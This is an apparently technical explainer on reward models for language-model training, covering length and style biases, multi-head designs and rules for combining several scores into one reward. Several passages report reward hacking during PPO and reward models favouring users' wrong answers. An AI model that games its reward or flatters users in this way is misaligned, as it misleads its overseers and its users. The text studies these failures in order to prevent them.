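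In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested how length affects the choices of five reward models, including some of the strongest available. They started with correct and incorrect solutions to school mathematics problems, averaging about 170 to 180 words, then had a language model expand the correct ones to about 480 words. An older model chose the correct answer much more often once it was longer. Several newer models instead sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Their developers had chosen the training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

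The models also responded to cues other than length. When a correct answer began with an expression of doubt, their accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question the model could otherwise get right, the model favoured the user's answer between 24% and 63% of the time. These reward models return a single score, but a head on the same kind of network could use the same cues.

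Fein and colleagues could remove some of these biases without retraining. They averaged the hidden states of long answers and of short ones, and took the difference as the direction in which the network represents length. Then they removed that direction from each new hidden state:

$$h' = h - (p^\top h)\,p$$

Here $h$ is the original hidden state and $p$ is the unit vector in the length direction. A head that multiplies $h'$ by its weights can no longer use anything stored along $p$. Removing $p$ reduced the length bias but lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, from 70.1% to 69.3%. The same method also reduced the bias against expressions of doubt. It did not solve the problem of agreeing with users, because removing the direction for agreement also made the models less likely to agree when the user was right.

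### ODIN: a head for length, then thrown away

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, separated length from quality during training instead. Their reward model has one head for each, and the Bradley–Terry loss applies to the sum of the two scores. Three further terms push the heads apart:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big((r_Q + r_L)_{\text{chosen}} - (r_Q + r_L)_{\text{rejected}}\big) + |\rho(r_Q, L)| - \rho(r_L, L) + |w_Q^\top w_L|$$

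Here $r_Q$ and $r_L$ are the quality and length scores, $L$ is the number of tokens, and $\rho$ is the correlation across a batch of answers. The second term penalises any correlation between the quality score and length, while the third rewards correlation between the length score and length. The last term is smallest when the heads' weights, $w_Q$ and $w_L$, are at right angles and so use different directions of the hidden state. Setting the quality head's weights to zero would avoid both penalties on that head, so the researchers keep the weights at a fixed size. They discard the length head before reinforcement learning starts.

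On held-out comparisons, the rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.42 for an ordinary reward model to 0.01 for ODIN's quality head, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. But the drop in correlation, which is measured across all answers, overstates how much ODIN reduced the preference for the longer answer within each pair. The quality head agreed with people 82.4% of the time when they preferred the longer answer, but only 45.4% of the time when they preferred the shorter one. People chose the longer answer in 66% of pairs. Together, these figures imply that the quality head chose the longer answer in about 73% of pairs, compared with 78% for the ordinary model.

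ODIN still produced better policies. Chen and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with many different settings and compared GPT-4's judgements of policies whose answers had similar lengths. ODIN did better at almost every length, even against ordinary reward models combined with a length penalty and more tuning. Eight students who compared answers to 60 prompts in each test also preferred the ODIN policies, and their preference was stronger for longer answers.

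In a later PPO test by Zhang and colleagues, training against ODIN made the answers worse, and they conclude that correcting for length alone isn't enough to prevent reward hacking. This fits Lamparth and colleagues' finding that a length penalty made answers more confident. Developers who use ODIN also have to know in advance which cue to remove, and there is no way to measure misplaced confidence or flattery that is as simple as measuring length.

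### Values against style

In *EValueSteer*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied how a reward model chooses when one answer has the content a user prefers and the other has the style. They had GPT-4o write pairs of answers expressing opposing values, for example on religion or immigration, then rewrite each answer in 16 styles, covering every combination of long or short, easy or hard to read, confident or hesitant, and warm or cold. They also created 288 imaginary users by combining 18 sets of values, based on the World Values Survey, with the 16 styles. This gave 165,888 comparisons in which a model had to choose the answer that suited the user.

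In some of these comparisons, one answer matched the user's values and the other matched the user's preferred style. All six models tested (two trained reward models and four general language models acting as judges) chose the style-matching answer more often, by an average of 32.8 percentage points (roughly 66% to 34%). For Skywork-Qwen, one of the trained reward models, the gap was 46.6 points.

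The models still favored style over values when Ghate and colleagues included four statements on each in the user descriptions. The original descriptions had about 200 statements on values and only four on style, which might have made the style statements easier to use. Neither choice was strictly wrong, because the models hadn't been told which preference mattered more, but the result suggests that style can outweigh content when a single score has to reflect both.

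Models also had difficulty finding the relevant preference. With the full description of a user, even the best models chose correctly less than 75% of the time, compared with over 99% when they received only the relevant details. The second figure is high partly because the researchers kept only conversations on which GPT-4.1 had succeeded with those details.

### Testing whether each head does its own job

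A model with several heads can be tested the same way, by making one quality worse and seeing which scores fall. Wang, Wu and colleagues did this with a 4-billion-parameter version of their model, whose heads score accuracy, compliance with instructions, clarity, coverage and fidelity to the context or story. A language model edited 200 good answers in five ways, each time damaging one quality, and people checked and corrected the edits. The table shows the average fall in each score, on a scale from 1 to 5.

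| Quality damaged | Accuracy head | Compliance head | Clarity head | Coverage head | Fidelity head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | **0.15** | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Compliance | 0.33 | **0.63** | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Clarity | 0.63 | 0.86 | **0.93** | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Coverage | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.07 | **0.14** | 0.08 |
| Fidelity | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.10 | **0.17** |

In every row, the score from the head for the damaged quality fell most, which Wang, Wu and colleagues take as evidence that the heads are distinct. But the other heads' scores fell by half to three-quarters as much on average. The accuracy score also fell four times as much when edits made the writing unclear as when they made the facts wrong. This may be because the clarity edits were more severe, or because unclear writing can obscure facts. Even so, a developer couldn't assume that a low accuracy score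 means a factual error.

In a second check, Wang, Wu and colleagues tested whether each score contains information that the other four don't. For each criterion, they removed the part of the score that the other four predicted, did the same with the ratings used for training, and correlated what remained. Each head matched its own criterion best, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.79. The heads therefore reproduce real distinctions in the ratings, but the ratings themselves could be wrong, because they came from two language models that could have halo effects of their own.

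Developers can make the editing test stricter by keeping answer length constant and making the edits about equally severe. They can also borrow RM-Bench's design and pair every level of one quality with every level of another, such as right and wrong answers in short and long versions. Making an answer longer without changing its content should raise the verbosity score and leave the correctness score unchanged.

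## How can several scores be combined into one reward?

Even if every head measured exactly what its name suggests, ranking answers would still require a single number. A scalarisation is a rule that turns several scores into one. The choice of rule can change which answer ranks first, as an invented example shows.

Suppose a user asks how to store cooked rice safely. Answer A is thorough and pleasant to read but gets the main fact wrong. Answer B is adequate in every respect. Answer C is accurate but leaves out most of what the user wanted to know.

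| Answer | Helpfulness | Correctness | Style |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | −2 | 2 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | −1 | 3 | 0 |

Higher scores are better on all three criteria, and zero is the score of a reference answer that is just good enough. The scores use the units of the Bradley–Terry model, so a judge of correctness would prefer A to the reference answer 12% of the time.

### Weighted sums

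The simplest rule is a weighted sum, where $w_k$ is the weight on criterion $k$ and $s_k$ is the answer's score:

$$R = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k s_k$$

With all the weights set to 1, A gets 3 points, C gets 2 and B gets 1.5. A wins despite its error because its high scores for helpfulness and style outweigh its low score for correctness.

A larger weight on correctness makes C the winner, but a developer who prefers B because it has no serious fault can't make it win with any set of non-negative weights. The average of A's and C's scores is (1, 0.5, 1), which is at least as good as B on every criterion, so either A or C always has a higher total than B.

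*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) reports that weighted sums are the dominant approach in practice and lists their weaknesses, including sensitivity to the scales of the scores. Weighted sums take little compute, and their weights fix how much a gain on one criterion offsets a loss on another.

Nvidia's HelpSteer2 team, Wang, Dong and colleagues, used these weights to test two reward models:

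| Criterion | Weight, 70B model | Weight, 340B model |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Correctness | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Coherence | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| Complexity | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Verbosity | −0.40 | −0.33 |

Because verbosity has a negative weight, the wordier of two otherwise equal answers gets a lower reward. In the 70B model, an extra point of verbosity lowers the reward as much as losing half a point of correctness. The other weights allow some worrying trade-offs. If correctness falls from 3 (mostly accurate) to 1 (mostly wrong), the reward drops by 1.6, but one more point each of helpfulness, coherence and complexity adds 1.65.

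The weight on helpfulness is more than twice as large in one model as in the other. This may mean little, because the ratings for helpfulness and correctness are nearly the same. Moving weight between these two ratings barely changes the ranking of answers, so a search for the best weights can't determine how much each should get.

Wang, Dong and colleagues searched for the weights that worked best on RewardBench itself. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) object in *ENCORE* that this risks leaking test data into the model, and that weights found this way often need retuning for a new dataset. The leak probably raised the scores only slightly, because there were only five weights and nearly 3,000 test prompts. A bigger concern is that weights tuned to RewardBench's prompts may not suit what users ask.

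To train policies, the same researchers used only the first three weights of the 70B model and dropped complexity and verbosity. Without a reward for complexity, a policy can't gain points just by choosing harder words, but it also no longer loses points for length. Answers still didn't get longer in their PPO run, averaging 1,514 characters before training and 1,497 after.

Equal weights are sometimes good enough. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains reasoning models for safety with a reward that includes three weighted terms. Training became unstable when one term had four times the weight of the others, and equal weights gave the best results on both safety benchmarks.

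### Weights that depend on the prompt

Correctness may matter more for a question about food safety than for a limerick, but fixed weights can't reflect that difference. ArmoRM, a 2024 reward model by Wang, Xiong and colleagues, computes new weights for each prompt.

"Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts" started with a Bradley–Terry reward model based on Llama 3 8B, froze its network and attached 19 heads. Five heads predict the ratings in HelpSteer, five predict those in UltraFeedback, five cover aspects of code such as readability, one covers safety, and three predict overall scores from other datasets. The researchers rescaled all ratings to run from 0 to 1. They kept similar criteria separate, such as the two versions of helpfulness, because different judges had rated them using different guidelines. Each answer had only some of the 19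 ratings, so the loss ignored the missing ones. Because the network was frozen, the researchers could fit the heads by ordinary linear regression, without a graphics processor.

#### Subtracting verbosity

Most of the scores rose with the verbosity score. Nvidia's search could counteract this with a negative weight, but ArmoRM's weights can't be negative. Wang, Xiong and colleagues therefore subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score $r_v$ from each score $r_k$:

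$$r'_k = r_k - \lambda_k r_v$$

They chose each $\lambda_k$ so that the adjusted score had no correlation with verbosity across the answers in UltraFeedback. For the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, this means setting the covariance to zero:

$$\text{Cov}(r_k - \lambda_k r_v,\; r_v) = \text{Cov}(r_k, r_v) - \lambda_k \text{Var}(r_v) = 0$$

$$\lambda_k = \frac{\text{Cov}(r_k, r_v)}{\text{Var}(r_v)}$$

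Suppose a helpfulness score has a standard deviation of 0.2, verbosity has one of 0.15, and the two correlate at 0.6. Their covariance is 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.018 and the variance of verbosity is 0.15² = 0.0225, so $\lambda_k$ is 0.018 / 0.0225 = 0.8. ArmoRM uses Spearman's correlation, which compares ranks. No such formula exists for ranks, so $\lambda_k$ has to be found by trying values until the correlation reaches zero.

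The subtraction penalises useful detail and padding alike. It also removes only the average relationship between the scores and verbosity in UltraFeedback, which may not hold for the answers a policy produces during training.

#### The gating network

A small gating network then chooses the weights. It has three hidden layers of 1,024 units, and its input is the hidden state at the end of the prompt, which the reward model has to compute anyway. Its outputs are positive and add up to 1. If $g_k(x)$ is the weight it gives criterion $k$ for prompt $x$, the reward is

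$$R = \sum_{k=1}^{K} g_k(x)\, r'_k$$

Wang, Xiong and colleagues trained the gating network with the Bradley–Terry loss on about a million preference pairs from ten datasets, keeping everything else frozen. Because ratings lie between 0 and 1 and the weights add up to 1, the rewards for two answers usually differ by only a fraction of a point. The Bradley–Terry model would give two such answers nearly equal chances of being preferred, so the loss multiplies the rewards by a trainable factor that starts at 100.

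For the question about rice, a gating network might give helpfulness a weight of 0.2, correctness 0.7 and style 0.1. C would then win with 1.9 points, against 0.5 for B and −0.6 for A. If the same scores belonged to three limericks, the network might use weights of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, and A would win with 2.1. B still can't win, because the reward for any one prompt is still a weighted sum.

#### Did the gating help?

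On RewardBench, ArmoRM did much better than the Bradley–Terry model that supplied its network:

| RewardBench category | Bradley–Terry (%) | ArmoRM (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 99.4 | 96.9 |
| Difficult chat | 65.1 | 76.8 |
| Safety | 87.8 | 92.2 |
| Reasoning | 86.4 | 97.3 |
| Older preference test sets (half weight) | 74.9 | 74.3 |
| Overall | 83.6 | 89.0 |

ArmoRM's score nearly matched the 89.3 of Nvidia's 340-billion-parameter model and beat the 85.7 of a model of ArmoRM's size that reads both answers together. The gain over the Bradley–Terry model came from everything ArmoRM added, including 19 kinds of ratings and 80,000 preference pairs from a mathematics dataset. Wang, Xiong and colleagues didn't test a version with fixed weights, so we can't tell from their results how much the gating network contributed.

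Li and colleagues later made that comparison, using a different reward model with ten safety criteria. A gating network scored 86.0% on RewardBench's safety tasks and equal weights scored 85.5%, so gating hardly helped. It may help more when prompts vary more.

### A soft logical "and"

Even when the weights depend on the prompt, a high score on one criterion can still make up for a serious fault on another. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) instead derives a rule for combining scores from the goal that an answer should be good on every criterion.

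They call an answer good on criterion $k$ if a judge would prefer it to a reference answer on that criterion. Let $z_k$ be the centred score, meaning the answer's score minus the reference answer's. The Bradley–Terry model then gives the probability that the answer is good as

$$P(\text{good on } k) = \sigma(z_k) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z_k}}$$

The trained policy should favour answers that are likely to be good on everything, without straying too far from the starting model. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues write this target as

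$$\pi_{\text{target}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\; P(\text{good on all} \mid x, y)^{1/\beta}$$

A smaller $\beta$ pushes the policy harder towards good answers. Earlier work had established which policy earns the highest expected reward $u$ after a KL penalty with coefficient $\beta$:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\; e^{u(x,y)/\beta}$$

The two expressions agree if $u$ is the logarithm of the probability that the answer is good on all criteria. If the judgements on different criteria are independent, that probability is the product of the separate probabilities. Its logarithm is a sum:

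$$u(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \log \sigma(z_k)$$

On helpfulness and correctness alone, response A scores (3, −2) and response B scores (0.5, 0.5). Both pairs add up to 1, so an unweighted sum treats the responses as equal. Summing the log-sigmoids of the scores instead gives −0.05 − 2.13 = −2.18 for A and −0.47 − 0.47 = −0.95 for B. With $\beta$ = 1, an ideal training run on the log-sigmoid reward would raise the ratio of B's probability to A's to about 3.4 times its value in the starting model.

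B also wins with style included:

| Answer | Plain sum | Log-sigmoid sum | Chance of being good on all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | −2.30 | 10% |
| B | 1.5 | −1.42 | 24% |
| C | 2 | −2.05 | 13% |

The log-sigmoid rises almost in a straight line when a score is far below zero and levels off when the score is above zero. Raising a score from −4 to −3 adds nearly a full point to the reward, while raising it from 3 to 4 adds only 0.03. A policy therefore gains most by raising its lowest scores and gains little by pushing a high score to an extreme, where the reward model is least likely to be reliable.

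#### What the rule assumes

The independence assumption applies to judgements of a single answer to a given prompt. Knowing that a judge found that answer helpful must not change the probability that the judge found it harmless. Helpfulness and harmlessness can still rise or fall together across different answers.

Halo effects and overlapping criteria both break this assumption. Suppose two heads measure the same thing and each gives an answer a 60% chance of being good. The true chance that it is good on both is 60%, but the formula gives 36%. HelpSteer2's helpfulness and correctness scores nearly fit this case, so the formula would count many faults twice.

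The reference answer sets the point where the reward levels off. A lower reference on helpfulness makes that criterion easier to satisfy, so the policy has more incentive to improve harmlessness. Choosing references therefore replaces choosing weights and requires similar judgement. In their experiments, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues set references at the median or the 75th percentile of the starting model's scores, partly to match the weights that had worked best for a plain sum.

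#### Experiments with helpfulness and harmlessness

The researchers trained two small reward models, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, on conversations that the AI company Anthropic collected. The policy was the smallest version of Google's PaLM 2. They compared the log-sigmoid rule with a weighted sum of the raw scores, using the best of the nine pairs of weights they tried.

An answer counted as a success if a larger reward model scored it above the starting model's median on both criteria. The log-sigmoid rule produced successes more often than the weighted sum, both under best-of-n, with up to 191 answers per prompt, and under PPO. Under PPO, its advantage was greatest far from the starting model, where the weighted sum led to severe reward hacking. It also did better close to the starting model, where there was little hacking to prevent, so rewarding answers for doing well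 on both criteria seems to have helped in itself. Its answers also had more evenly matched scores on the two criteria.

This test favors the log-sigmoid rule because it counts only answers that do well on both criteria. A developer willing to accept some harmful answers in exchange for much more helpful ones might still prefer the weighted sum. The larger reward model, not human judges, scored the answers. It was trained on the same preference data as the two smaller ones, so it could share their biases.

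A separate experiment on helpfulness alone tested each of the rule's two steps without the other. Subtracting the reference score without applying the log-sigmoid changed nothing, as the theory predicts. Applying the log-sigmoid without subtracting a reference made the results worse, because the arbitrary zero of a Bradley–Terry score can differ from prompt to prompt. The rule therefore requires a sensible reference for each prompt.

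#### Related rules

OpenAI used a simpler version of the same idea to train GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, give each answer to a safety-related prompt a helpfulness score $h$ and a safety score $s$, both between 0 and 1, and set the reward to

$$R = h \cdot s$$

A response with a severe violation gets a safety score of 0 and no reward, however helpful it is. A bare refusal also gets little reward. A safe answer can score well by doing what the user asked or, if that isn't allowed, by offering useful alternatives.

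Multiplying probabilities ranks answers in the same order as adding their logarithms, so B would win under this rule too. In training, however, the product rewards a policy much less for improving its worst answers. Raising a probability from 1% to 2% adds 0.01 to the product when the other factor is 1, but adds 0.69 to the sum of logarithms. The product also lets a high score on one objective offset a lower score on another, so an answer with helpfulness 1 and safety 0.5 gets the same reward as one with helpfulness 0.5 and safety 1.

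In a controlled experiment on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, Yuan and colleagues compared their method with training a model to either comply or refuse. Their method made answers safer when a request could have a good or bad purpose, and safety stayed about the same for clearly harmless and clearly malicious requests. This supports the method as a whole but doesn't show that multiplying scores works better than adding them.

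*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) uses the plain sigmoid of a single centred score. The reward is the probability of beating a reference answer, averaged over several references. This reward levels off for very bad answers as well as very good ones.

Evidence from outside chat also supports non-linear rules. *C-MORAL* (2026) trained a language model to improve several properties of a molecule at once while preserving its basic structure. When the reward was the plain average of the scores, reinforcement learning made the results worse, apparently because the model improved the easy properties at the expense of others. Non-linear rules mostly prevented this.

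*Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) lists other families, including Tchebycheff scalarisation and methods that impose constraints during training. In its basic form, the Tchebycheff rule judges an answer by the criterion on which it falls furthest short of a target. If the target is the best score on each criterion in the example, (3, 3, 2), A's largest shortfall is 5 points, C's is 4 and B's is 2.5. B wins again, this time without assumptions about probabilities or independence. The drawback is that an answer gets no credit for improving on any criterion except its worst.

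### Switching between scores

Another approach is to let one score decide when there is a risk and use the other the rest of the time. Meta did this for the chat models in *Llama 2* (2023), with one reward model for safety and another for helpfulness:

$$R = \begin{cases} R_{\text{safety}} & \text{if the prompt is flagged as risky or } R_{\text{safety}} < 0.15 \\ R_{\text{help}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

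Both scores run from 0 to 1. After choosing one score, Meta converted it back to an unbounded scale and standardised it, which made training more stable and kept the reward balanced against the KL penalty.

Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because a single model would have had to learn to prefer full answers in general but refusals to unsafe prompts. On Meta's helpfulness comparisons, the helpfulness model was right 63.2% of the time and the safety model 56.2%. On the safety comparisons, the safety model was right 64.5% of the time and the helpfulness model 62.8%, a much smaller gap.

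On Meta's test set, the threshold of 0.15 caught only 55% of unsafe answers, and 89% of the answers it caught were unsafe. The unsafe answers it missed would have received their helpfulness scores unless the prompt was flagged. A higher threshold would catch more of them, but it would also switch more safe answers to the safety score.

The jump at the threshold can also reward an unsafe answer more than a safe one, because the rule treats safety and helpfulness scores as if they were on the same scale. On an unflagged prompt, an answer with a safety score of 0.14 gets a reward of 0.14, while a perfectly safe but useless answer with a helpfulness score of 0.05 gets only 0.05. Even just above the threshold, further improvements in safety don't increase the reward.

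In the rice example, a similar rule could use the correctness score if it is below zero and the helpfulness score otherwise. A would get −2, B 0.5 and C −1, so B would score highest. If the prompt were flagged as one where errors are dangerous, only correctness would count, and C would score highest with 3.

Developers still use switching rules. *RUBAS* (2026), which trains AI agents to act safely, gives a fixed reward of −0.5 to any run that hits the token limit before finishing. Finished runs get a rubric score, minus 0.6 if the final response contains no reasoning. A program can check without error whether a run finished, so the switch doesn't depend on an uncertain threshold. The size of the fixed penalty still matters, because a finished run with no reasoning in its final response gets a lower reward than an unfinished run if its rubric score is below 0.1.

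### Weights from the ratings themselves

Tuned weights and gating networks both require preference data. Li and colleagues' method, ENCORE, needs only the ratings that a multi-head reward model learns from. It gives less weight to criteria whose ratings have high entropy, a measure of how evenly they are spread over the scale:

$$H_k = -\sum_{v} p_k(v) \log p_k(v) \qquad\qquad w_k = \frac{e^{-H_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-H_j/\tau}}$$

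Here $p_k(v)$ is the share of answers that received rating $v$ on criterion $k$, and $\tau$, normally 2, controls how strongly entropy counts. The entropy is 0 if every answer gets the same rating and 1.61 if ratings are spread evenly over a five-point scale.

Li and colleagues argue that evenly spread ratings resemble random guesses. They had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model rate about 70,000 pairs of answers on ten safety criteria, then measured each criterion's accuracy, meaning how often it favoured the answer people had preferred. Across the ten criteria, accuracy had a correlation of −0.93 with entropy, which is higher when ratings are more evenly spread.

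They also offer a theorem that a "maximally entropic" criterion gets almost no weight if the weights are learned from preferences. The theorem defines such a criterion as one that doesn't rate correct answers higher than incorrect ones, so it only shows that useless criteria get little weight, which is true whatever their entropy.

Low entropy doesn't make a criterion useful. A criterion that gives every answer a 4 has an entropy of 0 and gets the largest possible weight, though it can't distinguish any two answers. A criterion that ranks every pair correctly has to give the two answers in each pair different ratings, so no single rating can make up more than half the total. Its entropy is at least 0.69, so it gets a lower weight than the criterion that rates every answer 4.

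HelpSteer2 suggests that the pattern may not extend beyond safety. Its helpfulness ratings have a standard deviation of 1.27, compared with 0.65 for coherence, so helpfulness almost certainly has higher entropy. ENCORE would therefore give coherence more weight. Yet *HelpSteer2-Preference* reports a correlation of 0.90 between raters' preferences and the difference in helpfulness ratings. Nearly all the answers were coherent, so coherence is unlikely to predict preferences that well.

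ENCORE did improve accuracy on RewardBench's safety tasks:

| Weights | First network (%) | Second network (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One criterion chosen at random | 76.4 | 78.1 |
| Random weights | 84.2 | 80.6 |
| Equal weights | 85.5 | 77.7 |
| Gating network | 86.0 | not tested |
| ENCORE | 88.5 | 83.1 |

In the first network, the improvement over equal weights was mostly on questions a model shouldn't answer (79.4% to 91.9%), while in the second it was mostly on harmless questions that sound dangerous (42.0% to 68.8%). With $\tau$ = 2 and a five-point scale, ENCORE can give one criterion at most about 2.2 times the weight of another, so it is a fairly mild correction to equal weights.

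In the rice example, suppose the entropy is 0.7 for correctness and 1.5 for both helpfulness and style. The weights are then about 0.43 for correctness and 0.29 for each of the other two, and C wins. If style had the low entropy instead, A would win, even though the three answers had not changed. A developer who has preference labels can measure each criterion's accuracy directly, which is safer than inferring it from entropy. ENCORE is most useful for safety criteria when no such labels exist.

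### What each rule assumes

| Rule | What it assumes about the scores | Winner in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | A point on one criterion is always worth the same number of points on another | A, with equal weights |
| Prompt-dependent weights | The exchange rate is fixed for each prompt, and preference data reveal what it should be | C for a factual question, A for a limerick |
| Sum of log-sigmoids | Scores follow the Bradley–Terry model, the reference is good enough, and judgements on different criteria are independent | B |
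| Product | Scores run from 0 to 1, and 0 means complete failure | B |
| Tchebycheff | Scores share a scale, and only the largest shortfall matters | B |
| Switching | One score detects failures reliably, and both scores share a scale | B, or C if the prompt is flagged |
| Entropy weights | Criteria with less evenly spread ratings predict preferences better | C or A, depending on the other ratings |

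## Why does a criterion's weight differ from its influence?

A criterion influences a ranking only through the differences it creates between candidate answers, and its weight is just one part of that. Suppose a reward adds a correctness score of 0 or 1 to a style score from 0 to 10, with equal weights. Four answers to the same prompt get these scores:

| Answer | Correctness | Style | Plain sum | Sum after dividing by standard deviations |
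|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.39 |
| X | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0.72 |
| Y | 0 | 6 | 6 | −0.72 |
| Z | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0.39 |

The plain sum ranks the answers in the same order as style alone, so both correct answers come last. X ranks first in the final column, which uses scores standardized by subtracting each criterion's average and dividing by its standard deviation (3.6 for style and 0.5 for correctness). A developer could get the same ranking by giving correctness about seven times the weight of style.

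If the criteria are uncorrelated, the correlation between the total and criterion $k$ is

$$\frac{w_k \sigma_k}{\sqrt{\sum_j (w_j \sigma_j)^2}}$$

where $w_k$ is the weight and $\sigma_k$ the standard deviation among the answers. With equal weights and standard deviations of 10 and 1, the correlations are 0.995 and 0.10. Dividing each score by its own standard deviation makes both 0.71. *MO-GRPO* (2025) proves the general result, which is $1/\sqrt{K}$ for $K$ uncorrelated rewards.

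A criterion's influence depends on how much its scores vary among answers to the same prompt. If every answer gets 8 out of 10 for style, style has no influence. GRPO also divides by a standard deviation, but only after adding the scores, so style would still decide the order in the earlier example.

Developers don't always want every criterion to have equal influence. *Plan-R1* (2025), which trains a model to plan trajectories, points out that reward scales can encode priorities, and that dividing rewards by their spread can then distort training.

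### Reward gain

Rubric scores can have unequal influence even when a judge uses the same scale for every criterion. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied judges that output "Yes" or "No" for whether an answer satisfies a criterion. The score $D_k$ is the logarithm of the probability of "Yes" minus the logarithm of the probability of "No", so it moves further from zero as the judge assigns more probability to the likelier answer.

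They define a criterion's reward gain as the gap between the average score of answers that truly satisfy it ($Y_k = 1$) and the average score of those that don't ($Y_k = 0$):

$$\Delta_k = \text{mean}(D_k \text{ where } Y_k = 1) - \text{mean}(D_k \text{ where } Y_k = 0)$$

The PointRubric dataset labels whether each answer satisfies each criterion, so it can be used to measure how much satisfying a criterion raises the score. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the gains averaged 22, with a standard deviation of about 9. Satisfying one criterion could therefore raise the score far more than satisfying another with the same weight.

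Suppose a rubric for a question about a medicine has three criteria. The first is whether the answer gives the dose, and the judge scores it 20 if it does and −4 if it doesn't, a gain of 24. The other two, a warning about side effects and advice on when to see a doctor, are less clear-cut. The judge gives 5 for each one the answer satisfies and −4 for each one it doesn't, a gain of 9. Answer P includes the warning and the advice but not the dose, so its average score is 2. Answer Q includes only the dose, but it wins with an average of 4.

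Fan and colleagues split the difference between the rewards of two answers, $i$ and $j$, into three parts:

$$R_i - R_j = \underbrace{\frac{\bar\Delta (S_i - S_j)}{K}}_{B} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k (\Delta_k - \bar\Delta)(Y_{ik} - Y_{jk})}_{G} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k (\varepsilon_{ik} - \varepsilon_{jk})}_{E}$$

Here $S_i$ is the number of criteria that answer $i$ satisfies and $\bar\Delta$ is the average gain. $B$ is what the difference in rewards would be if all gains were equal and the judge had no noise. $G$ comes from unequal gains and favours the answer that satisfies the high-gain criteria. $E$ is noise, and $\varepsilon_{ik}$ is how far a score lies from the judge's average for answers with the same label.

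For P and Q, the average gain is 14, so $B$ is 4.7 in P's favour. $G$ is −6.7 and $E$ is zero, which leaves Q ahead by 2. But unequal gains can also help when the better answer satisfies the high-gain criteria. On PointRubric, Mistral-7B's scores put 99.0% of pairs in the right order when $G$ favoured the better answer, and 86.4% when it favoured the worse one.

### Equal gains, worse rankings

The obvious remedy is to make the gains equal. Fan and colleagues did this by taking each criterion's score, subtracting its average for unsatisfactory answers, and dividing the result by the criterion's gain. This requires the true labels, which a developer wouldn't normally have, so their results should show the remedy at its best.

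Instead, the rankings got worse. With Mistral-7B on PointRubric, the main measure, Exact, fell from 75.30% to 70.26%. Exact is the share of prompts for which the rewards put all the answers in the right order, meaning that answers that satisfy more criteria rank higher.

Fan and colleagues explain that dividing by a small gain leaves more noise than dividing by a large one. If the noise in the judge's scores has a standard deviation of 3 on every criterion, dividing by a gain of 24 reduces it to 0.125, while dividing by a gain of 9 reduces it only to 0.33. Dividing by the gain therefore removes $G$ but makes $E$ worse. A small gain can also indicate that the judge has trouble assessing the criterion, in which case the criterion should have less influence, as it does in the raw scores.

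The experiment probably exaggerates the harm. When all the answers to a prompt satisfied a criterion, or none did, there was no gain to divide by, so that criterion kept its raw scores. Such a criterion can't affect the true ranking, but its noise stayed on the raw scale, where the average gain was 22, while the rescaled criteria had gains of 1. This happened to at least one criterion in 27% of PointRubric's prompts and 79% of those in a second dataset, RubricHub-6.

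Running the test on the judge's probability of "Yes" largely avoids this mismatch, because those scores already lie between 0 and 1. Equalising the gains still lowered Exact in all four combinations of judge and dataset, by 0.9 to 5.5 points, compared with 2.5 to 15.0 points for the raw scores.

### Clipping extreme scores

Fan and colleagues propose an alternative that leaves the gains unequal but limits how much any one criterion can contribute. Their method takes all the scores for a prompt, across answers and criteria, and splits them into a low and a high cluster so that scores lie as close as possible to their cluster's median. It then raises any score below the lower median to that median, and lowers any score above the upper median to that median. No criterion can then change the difference between two rewards by more than the distance between the medians, divided by the number of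 criteria.

In the medicine example, the six scores are −4, −4, −4, 5, 5 and 20, and the medians are −4 and 5. Clipping lowers Q's 20 to 5, which reduces Q's average to −1. P's average stays at 2, so P wins.

The table shows Exact, in percent, for the two judges on both datasets:

| Scores | Mistral-7B, PointRubric | Mistral-7B, RubricHub-6 | Qwen3.6-27B, PointRubric | Qwen3.6-27B, RubricHub-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
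| Raw | 75.3 | 14.9 | 84.9 | 37.0 |
| Raw, with equal gains | 70.3 | 12.4 | 79.1 | 22.0 |
| Yes or no only | 31.4 | 2.3 | 62.8 | 17.2 |
| Probability of "Yes" | 74.6 | 13.5 | 85.1 | 36.1 |
| Clipped | 77.2 | 16.1 | 85.4 | 42.1 |

Counting yes-or-no verdicts does badly partly because it produces many ties, which count as errors under Exact. Clipping did best throughout, but with Qwen3.6-27B on PointRubric it beat probabilities by only one prompt out of 417. Switching from Mistral-7B to the better judge improved the raw scores more than clipping did. RubricHub-6's labels also came from a model rather than people.

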